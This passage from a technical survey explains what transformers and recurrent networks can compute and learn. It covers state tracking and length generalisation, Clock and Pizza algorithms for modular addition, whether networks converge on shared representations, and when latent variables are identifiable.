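| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The wall blocks the sixth move, and from then on the total is too high by one. We can correct this by looking back from the end until the totals have taken four different values, as many as there are cells. Here that stretch starts at the third move, and its totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. The walker can't produce four different totals on four cells without reaching a wall, and it was at a wall when the total last reached its highest or lowest value in the stretch. The highest total, 4, came later than the lowest, 1, so the walker was at the right-hand wall, in cell 3, when the total was 4. The total has since fallen by 2, so the walker is now in cell 1.

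In Theorem 3, the first layer computes the running totals and the second finds the wall. Two layers are enough for inputs of any length and any number of cells, if the feedforward network can take the minimum of several numbers in one operation. The general method of Theorem 2 would need more layers for a longer line.

### Why five cups are harder than four

With five cups, the decomposition into counters fails. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, 60 take an even number of swaps. These 60 form a group that cannot be decomposed into smaller groups and is not itself a counter, so five cups give a non-solvable semiautomaton. Liu and colleagues say the smallest example has 60 states, counting each of these rearrangements as a state, but tracking a single ball under five cups takes only five states.

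Theorem 4 is about whether a transformer of fixed depth could still do it. The answer depends on two classes of problems in the theory of circuits:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that may take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates, each with a small fixed number of inputs, can solve in a depth proportional to log T.

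Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, if its width is polynomial in T and it stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log T. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into tracking a non-solvable semiautomaton, such as the five cups. If such a transformer could follow the five cups through inputs of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most researchers assume that they differ, and Yang, Veseli and colleagues still treated this as an assumption in August 2026, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*.

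The theorem limits what happens as T grows. At T = 100, the tree method needs only seven rounds, so a transformer of ordinary depth has more than enough layers to track five cups.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues tested 19 semiautomata, including counters, walkers, the reversible car, nested brackets and rearrangements of four or five objects. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols and supplied the correct state at every position. Each network trained on at most a few million sequences, far too few for memorisation to help.

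For each of the 19, the best of 20 training runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences from the same distribution. The table gives some results at depths where the best run exceeded 99%.

| Process | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on four cells | 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Parity | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Reversible car, four positions | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
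| Even rearrangements of five objects | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

The best runs show that ordinary training can find shallow solutions, but not that it does so reliably. For parity, the median accuracy across runs stayed below 99% at every depth up to 15 layers. Accuracy is measured per state, so a network at 99% makes an average of one mistake per 100-symbol sequence. No test set could cover every possible input, so the experiments can't establish that any of the networks was exact.

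You can't tell from the depths which semiautomata are solvable either. Rearrangements of four objects are solvable and those of five are not, yet both took 13 layers to pass 99% accuracy. The even rearrangements of five objects needed fewer layers than the even rearrangements of four, which reached only 90.9% with seven layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information about the sequence.

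Attention patterns give some evidence of the method one kind of network uses. In a four-layer transformer trained on the walker, attention in the first layer was spread evenly, as it would be for computing running totals. In the last layer, some of the attention fell on recent moments when the walker was at a wall, and none on anything earlier. This matches the construction in Theorem 3. Liu and colleagues examined attention in only a few models, and they don't claim that trained networks generally use the algorithms from their proofs. Determining which state-tracking algorithm trained language models use takes separate experiments.

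Accuracy also depended on how often the labels gave the correct state. When the labels revealed only part of each state, such as whether the walker was at a wall, transformers still reached at least 99.6% in their best runs. But when the researchers hid labels at random positions, transformers tracking five objects became much less accurate as the labels grew sparser. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design) stayed accurate at every level of sparsity. Transformers also handled sparse labels well on parity.

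### How a counting network can be wrong at almost no cost

A network that computes parity by counting 1s needs a lookup table from totals to answers. For strings of up to 100 bits, the table has 101 entries, one for each total from 0 to 100, and the answers alternate between even and odd. If all 101 are right, the network is an exact shortcut that gives the correct answer for every string of up to 100 bits, whatever its share of 1s.

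Training on fair coin flips gives little reason to get all the entries right. About 99.8% of 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so 31 entries cover nearly every case at the last position. Suppose the network has learned those 31 and gives even odds for the other 70 totals. The other totals turn up in about 0.18% of strings, so the expected loss at the last position rises by

0.0018 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0012 nats.

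Fewer than one final answer in 1,000 would be wrong. Even if the network put 90% of its probability on the wrong answer for all 70 totals, the extra loss would be only about 0.004 nats.

Now let each bit be a 1 with probability 80%. The average total is 80, and more than 99.9% of strings have over 65 ones. The network that was nearly perfect now performs at chance on almost all strings, although parity has not changed. It fails because of the missing entries, which make the partly learned shortcut a statistical one. Its shallowness is not the cause, since the exact network is just as shallow.

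A recurrent network that stores only the current parity has no such gaps, because its update rule covers just four cases (two states times two symbols) and a training string of ordinary length contains each of them many times.

In transformers trained on strings of 40 fair bits, the errors that Liu and colleagues traced to rare totals mostly fit this account of a simple lookup table. But the networks did worse in tests on unusually low totals than on unusually high ones, even though they had seen low totals in training. They had to give the state at every position, so low totals did occur, mostly near the start of a string. Adding a random shift to the position numbers during training greatly improved the results for low totals, which suggests that the networks had learned the totals together with the positions where they usually occur.

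Longer strings bring both new totals and new positions. When Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of network on up to 128 symbols, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length of 40 for both parity and nested brackets. Random shifts and removing the position information each helped, but the transformers still made errors. The LSTM made none at any length tested. Machine-learning researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on inputs longer than those in training.

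### Making the transformer take the steps

A transformer can also learn to work one step at a time. In scratchpad training, the sequence alternates between input symbols and the states they lead to. At test time, the network predicts a state, writes it into the sequence, and reads it back before processing the next symbol. The depth limit no longer matters because each prediction covers only one step.

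Scratchpad training alone did not improve length generalisation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A transformer can ignore the written states and still compute its answer from the whole input. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. The most useful nearby information is the previous state and the current symbol, which are the only inputs to the update rule. With both scratchpad training and the recency bias, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with different proportions of 1s.

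The repair loses the shortcut's speed advantage because the network must now make T predictions in a row. It also requires the true states as training data, so only someone who already knows the mechanism or can record its states can use it.

### Which processes carry over to longer inputs?

Theorem 2 concerns a network built for one length, and the network's two basic parts change as that length grows. The counter needs a larger lookup table, and the memory unit needs some of its weights to be larger so that attention can still single out the latest write among more positions. A transformer of fixed size that has learned either part at one length is therefore not guaranteed to work at ten times that length.

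Later theory made this precise with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but it can't compute parity. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under idealised training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) explains that this idealisation requires transformers trained on longer and longer inputs to all converge on the same underlying algorithm.

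Yang and colleagues worked out exactly which finite-automaton tasks C-RASP can express, and found a method for deciding whether it can express any given task. It cannot express either of the basic parts in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem, the memory unit and the indivisible groups. Tasks that look almost identical can differ in whether C-RASP can express them. For example, it can describe strings made up of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not strings made up of ab and aabb.

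They then trained transformers on 125 such tasks, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. On the tasks within C-RASP, accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training range. On the others it usually collapsed soon after length 50, even though the networks had scored 100% on new strings of the lengths used in training. For each task, the researchers chose the network size that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of up to five successful runs. This selection favours generalisation, so the results may overstate how well a typical training run generalises, and it makes the failures stronger evidence.

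Training on longer strings is not guaranteed to fix the problem. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) looks for a length N such that two idealised transformers that agree on all inputs up to N also roughly agree on every longer input. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in all cases, and that for one restricted class any algorithm needs exponentially long training strings. It also notes that success in experiments has always been partial. Transformers may generalise from length 40 to length 500, but their performance eventually declines as the strings get longer.

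### Costs that appear even on familiar inputs

A developer could avoid the problem by training the network on every input length it will ever be given. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data this requires. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn their main task, adding a list of numbers modulo m.

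Transformers needed far more data than recurrent networks as list length and m increased, unless they could write out intermediate results. For addition modulo 5 with lists of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it read the whole list and then wrote out the running sums. It needed about 2 million when it had to give each running sum alongside the corresponding number, the format Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments. Recurrent networks did better with the second format. They failed on longer lists when they had to write the sums out afterwards, probably because they could not hold the whole list in memory.

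Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether training at one length helps at another. It did for recurrent networks, but for transformers it made little difference and sometimes hurt, which indicates that the transformers learned a separate solution for each length. A transformer trained this way can have low loss across a range of lengths without containing any single rule that corresponds to the process's update.

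### Recurrence is not enough on its own

Only some forms of recurrence can track a state, so replacing a transformer with a recurrent network may not help. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), the most popular form cannot track a state. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that most state-space models, a family of recurrent networks designed for fast training, also fail on longer state-tracking inputs. Some newer versions succeed because the current input determines how they mix the components of the stored state.

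A looped transformer is another compromise. It applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more steps for a longer input without more weights. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (November 2026) tested one on a version of the five-cup problem. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap, and the network must say who holds which ball at the end. The researchers trained it on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and supplied only the final answer. The network ran one loop per swap.

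Both the looped model and an ordinary seven-layer transformer got every ball right in all new examples with 2 to 10 swaps. With 11 to 19 swaps, the looped model got every ball right in 90.6% of examples and the ordinary one in 28.1%. With 20 to 40 swaps, the scores were 4.6% and 0%, and with 40 to 80, both were close to chance. A larger looped model reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, while a 12-layer ordinary transformer still scored 0%.

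The looped model's advantage also depended on the input format. In the runs above, each swap was a single token and the network received no position numbers. When the researchers wrote each swap as several tokens and numbered the positions, the looped model again scored 100% on 2 to 10 swaps, but only 0.3% on 11 to 19.

Even a looped model with one loop per swap may not carry out one swap in each loop. Jung and colleagues found that running moderately more loops than there were swaps could improve the answers on longer sequences. They take this as a sign that the network gradually refines its whole answer. If so, its steps differ from those of the process it predicts.

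## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same computation?

Networks trained on the same task can reach equal accuracy but compute their answers differently, and even the order of the training examples can decide which computation a network learns. Large models trained on different data do represent their inputs in partly similar ways, which is some evidence of convergence. But two networks with similar representations can still use them differently.

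### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the best-studied case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks they examined most closely had learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. They found two algorithms that start from this representation.

A 12-hour clock is enough to show both. The number t is placed at an angle of 30t degrees, the point (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). A network adding 10 and 3, which should give 1, starts with 10 at 300°, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 at 90°, or (0, 1).

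The Clock algorithm adds the angles. 300° + 90° is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of the 1. Because the network stores coordinates and not angles, it needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These give (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30°. Both identities multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it computes weights from the inputs and multiplies other values by them.

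The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which doesn't require multiplying one input by the other. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which is how the algorithm got its name.

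To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a feedforward layer. For a midpoint (x, y), one version of the algorithm computes

( |x| − |y| , (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ).

In the example, this is (0.183, 0.095), at an angle of about 27°. The nearest hour is 1, at 30°. Trained networks use a more complicated version of the same approximation.

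Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble adding two numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. With 12 numbers evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums even though the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks therefore use several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

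The weakness also appears in the formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest at the correct answer. The second has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs.

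### How to tell Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always weighed all positions equally. The ordinary one behaved like the Clock algorithm and the other like the Pizza algorithm.

| Measurement | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in either input's vector | 99.4% | 33.4% |
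| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement distinguishes the algorithms because Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so changing either vector has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

The most direct evidence came from removing circles. With one circle left, the equal-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the equal-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

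To test what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. At a fixed width, networks with mostly equal attention learned Pizza and networks with mostly ordinary attention learned Clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher share of ordinary attention to learn Clock. Their explanation is that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which Clock depends on. Every network scored 100% on held-out sums, so accuracy could not distinguish the networks that learned Clock from those that learned Pizza.

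Clock and Pizza are far from the only algorithms these networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from several of its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the only number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4 is 1.

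The networks do something similar for a prime number such as 59, which doesn't split into smaller clocks like this. The neurons tied to one circle respond to answers that are close together on that circle. Each circle spaces the answers differently, so its neurons pick out a different group, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. McCracken and colleagues proved that if each neuron follows a simple wave, the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In fully connected networks with up to four layers, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. Transformers needed an additional kind of wave after the first layer.

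This common description is deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out their template, so the two results are compatible at this level of abstraction.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They analyzed all the neurons tied to one circle as a group, using their values just before the first feedforward layer applies its nonlinearity. In both kinds of transformer, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the values plotted along them formed the same filled disc, which is the shape that adding the two points produces. The disc appeared even in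 a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock.

Their own statistics still show differences between the two kinds of transformer. Neither of the original measures always tells them apart, but the distributions differ significantly on both, especially on how similarly the output responds to the two inputs. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also respond to a + b directly, as Clock requires. The evidence that the networks share a first step is strong, but it doesn't show that they are identical after that.

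The architecture also affects what a network computes. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a fully connected network the two vectors side by side, the network kept both points separate instead of adding them, and its activity hardly depended on the difference between the inputs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also gave fully connected networks the two numbers side by side, and their checks pointed to the Clock pattern rather than the Pizza pattern. A network's final scores can therefore follow the Clock formula even if its first layer doesn't add angles.

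Sager and colleagues also show that networks with the same algorithm can implement it differently. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons. When they made the training signal equally strong for every neuron, this rose to about 254, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out networks were more robust to having neurons deleted, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

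Some apparent differences between networks come from how researchers analyze them. An earlier study found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of basis. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The multiplication networks use the same kind of clock as the addition networks, but with the numbers in a different order.

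### Two ways to track a shuffle

The proofs about shallow networks showed that a transformer can track shuffled objects by combining neighbouring moves, but not that trained language models do this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every move. Most of the tests used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on ordinary text.

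Each model learned one of two methods. The associative algorithm is the tree method used in those proofs. The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the whole sequence amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, which it can do in a few layers by counting the odd moves. This halves the number of possible orders, and a tree-like procedure then finds the right one among those that remain.

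Li and colleagues distinguished the methods with activation patching, which means copying internal activations from one run of a model into another. They changed the first move in a sequence, which also changed the correct final order. They then ran the model on the changed sequence, but at one layer they restored the original activations at every position up to a chosen point. If the model returned to its original answer, the restored positions still held information that it needed.

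With the associative algorithm, information about the first move travels further along the sequence at each layer. Restoring the first few positions is therefore enough in the early layers, but the number of positions that need restoring grows exponentially in later layers.

With the parity-associative algorithm, the last position has already received the parity after a few layers, so restoring only the earlier positions can bring back everything about the original answer except its parity. The model should then give an order with the wrong parity if the changed first move altered the parity, and the original answer if it didn't. Averaged over many sequences, this produces a middle region where the patch works about half the time. Some models showed this region and others didn't, and the errors there had the wrong parity, as predicted.

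Probing results and attention patterns were consistent with the patching results. In the models with the parity pattern, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads focused on odd moves. In the others, a probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. No model showed the pattern expected from updating the order one move at a time. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

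The method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and much less on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text and the parity version if they started from random weights. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could still end up with different methods.

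The researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Training a model to predict parity first led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Training it first on artificial documents in which certain moves tended to occur together always led it to learn the associative one. Documents made of random moves had no such effect.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Models with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they already got the full order wrong. The associative models also tended to reach a slightly lower loss, so in this case the loss gave some evidence that the models differed, but not how. It is still an open question whether language models use either method to follow events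 described in ordinary text.

### The same picture from different networks

Differences in computation are easiest to see in networks that draw pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one image, which shows all of its outputs. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its values can be viewed as an image.

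Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the networks that produced those images to create the next generation. Users had no fixed target, and one line of images eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with an equivalent architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two images looked identical.

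The evolved network had symmetric patterns from its early layers onwards, and some of its neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face didn't become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry, with separate pieces of computation. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

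The researchers tested the difference by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the image. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the image usually remained a skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the whole picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The published examples are a selection, but the researchers released the complete set. They found the same contrast when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

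Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery explains much of this. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, and later images built on it. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be enough. When earlier experiments used it to target Picbreeder images directly, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks than it did for the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric internal patterns. The method worked best at a particular depth for each image, and networks pruned to the same size by other methods did not show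 the effect. The result was still less orderly than the evolved networks. Do and colleagues also note that Picbreeder images are products of human selection, which limits what these images can show about others.

The internal difference could matter when a network has to learn something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared fine-tuning evolved networks with fine-tuning networks trained by gradient descent, and concluded that the kind of representation found in the evolved networks helps preserve earlier learning.

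Kumar and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to large models, since they tested only simple networks, each trained on a single image. They don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. Large models have different architectures and see many examples of the same regularity, and the researchers accept that either difference could lead to more unified representations. They haven't shown that either does, and they offer no tested remedy for fractured representations.

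Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They say it might have learned one general way to count, or might just have learned separate ways that cover more cases. GPT-3's errors are also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single unreliable mechanism could be sensitive to the words in the question.

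### The case for convergence

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture or training data. A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text would come to organise the same things in similar ways.

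There is a good deal of evidence for some similarity between trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found it across different starting weights, widths, architectures, tasks and kinds of data. It also cites theorems showing that, for suitable generating processes, networks at the minimum loss must have matching representations.

Measuring similarity between large models is hard because two models may have different numbers of internal values. One solution is to compare neighbours. For each picture in a collection of captioned pictures, researchers find the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions in the language model, then count how many neighbours match. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

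Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are wider or deeper. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained when the inputs are paired at random. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Models still had similar sets of neighbours for each input, even between vision and language, but the similarity in the distances to those neighbours did not remain. For example, two models may both place a wolf among the nearest neighbours of a dog, but at different distances.

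This is the best recent support for a limited form of the hypothesis, but its interpretation is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour scores and the overall scores differ in what they compare as well as in the scale at which they compare it, so the contrast between them doesn't settle whether models agree locally and disagree globally.

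Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the evidence from neighbours. The original study used 1,024 pairs of images and texts. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may just be pictures of other animals, so two models can agree without making any fine distinctions. In a larger collection the neighbours are more specific, and they found that the agreement collapsed unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the size of the collection. Agreement also fell when images and texts no longer matched one to one. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure, but that there is no evidence they converge to a single detailed representation.

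The result also depends on which inputs researchers choose. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much vision models agree about individual images, and found that selecting images by this agreement could raise or lower the similarity between vision and language models.

### Would similar representations mean the same algorithm?

Even if two models represented their inputs identically, they might not use the same algorithm. Clock and Pizza both start by placing the numbers on the same circle, so a comparison of how they represent individual inputs would find a perfect match. They differ in the next step, where Clock maps all pairs with the same sum to one point and Pizza spreads them along a line.

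Comparing more layers would help, because two networks that represented every input identically at every layer would also have to transform those inputs in the same way at each layer. The tests of the Platonic hypothesis measure much less than this. They measure whether networks place the same inputs close together, and networks that do so can still process those inputs in very different ways.

Networks with different representations can also use the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues trained networks that spread the same periodic computation over very different numbers of neurons. The multiplication networks appeared to have no simple structure until researchers put the numbers in the right order.

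## When can the hidden variables behind the data be recovered?

Two networks can end up with different internal variables because training happened to lead them to different solutions. Sometimes, though, the variables are not identifiable, which means that the right set and a wrong one give exactly the same probability to every possible data set, so no optimiser can recover the right set.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 10 and standard deviation of 20.

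### Rotating two hidden variables

Suppose that two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, are independent and that each has a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder f, the function that turns latent variables into observations, produces the data x = f(z₁, z₂). The joint density of the latent variables is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane by any angle θ leaves it unchanged. The rotated variables are

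u₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

u₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ,

and they too are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A second model can use u₁ and u₂ as its latent variables, with a decoder that rotates them back and then applies f. It produces exactly the same data distribution as the first model. But if z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its brightness, a rotation by 45° makes each of the new variables an equal mixture of size and brightness.

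With n Gaussian variables and a linear decoder, counting also shows that the data can't determine the decoder. The data determine n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, but the decoder has n² coefficients. For ten variables, that gives 55 known numbers and 100 unknowns. The remaining 45 degrees of freedom are the angles of a rotation in ten dimensions.

### Why nonlinear decoders make it worse

Non-Gaussian latent variables solve the problem when the decoder is linear, but not when it can be any smooth invertible function. Georges Darmois's 1952 construction shows why. It works as follows for two observed variables, such as height and weight.

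1. Take height as the first latent variable.
2. For each person, find the share of people of the same height who weigh no more than that person. Take this share as the second latent variable.
3. At every height, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second variable is therefore independent of the first.
4. Let the decoder look up the weight that belongs to a given share at a given height. This returns the original pair exactly.

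A model can fit data on people's height and weight perfectly with two independent latent variables, one for height and one for a person's weight rank among people of the same height. A model that starts with weight and ranks people by height among those of equal weight fits just as well, as does one that starts with some combination of the two. Each latent variable can then be rescaled to have any distribution, including that of the true latent variable, so knowing the true distributions in advance would not help. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised this construction in 1999. For separate, unordered samples and an unrestricted decoder, assuming that the latent variables are independent is not enough to recover them.

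The alternative variables can have the same distribution as the true ones. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, start with two variables spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. They leave the points outside a central disc alone and rotate each point inside it around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The points remain evenly spread over the square, but with the settings in their illustration, the point (0.45, 0) moves to about (−0.02, −0.45).

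Ghosh and colleagues used this example against a theorem that Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan posted in 2021. Wang and Jordan's theorem was, roughly, that latent variables are identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. The original and the stirred variables both meet that condition because both fill the square. Wang and Jordan responded by adding another assumption, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what it requires of the data-generating process.

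### The disentanglement experiments

In the 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each variable corresponds to one factor, such as an object's colour or position, mostly using variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses each image into a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that pushes the variables towards independent Gaussians. Training uses no labels for the true factors.

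*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that the hidden variables behind arbitrary data cannot be recovered from the observations alone. If two or more hidden variables are independent and have a density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that uses only the observations cannot distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones.

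They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths for each method, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets. The true factors were known for these images, so the researchers could score each model. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

A user without labels would also have had trouble finding the good models, because reconstruction error and similar measures did not reliably identify them. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing settings that had scored well before. With the same data set and score but a new seed, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 54.9% when both the data set and the score changed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusions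 in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, using over 14,000 models on eight data sets.

The theorem allows any decoder, so real data may still have some structure that a method could exploit. The experiments indicate that the methods of the time did not do so reliably. Later researchers have mostly added information about the latent variables or restricted the decoder, then proved that recovery is possible under those conditions.

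### Hidden states and causal directions

The same problem arises with discrete hidden states. In *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, Blackwell and Koopmans (1957) studied a four-state Markov chain whose observer sees a 0 in two of the states and a 1 in the other two. They proved that, apart from special cases, the probabilities of eight strings of at most four symbols determine the probabilities of all longer strings. The chain's transition matrix has 12 free numbers, since each of its four rows must add up to 1, and eight probabilities cannot determine them all. Many different chains therefore produce the same output probabilities.

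A smaller example has three hidden states. A log records a 1 for each day that a machine works and a 0 for each day that it is down, and a breakdown can be minor or major. Here are two possible mechanisms:

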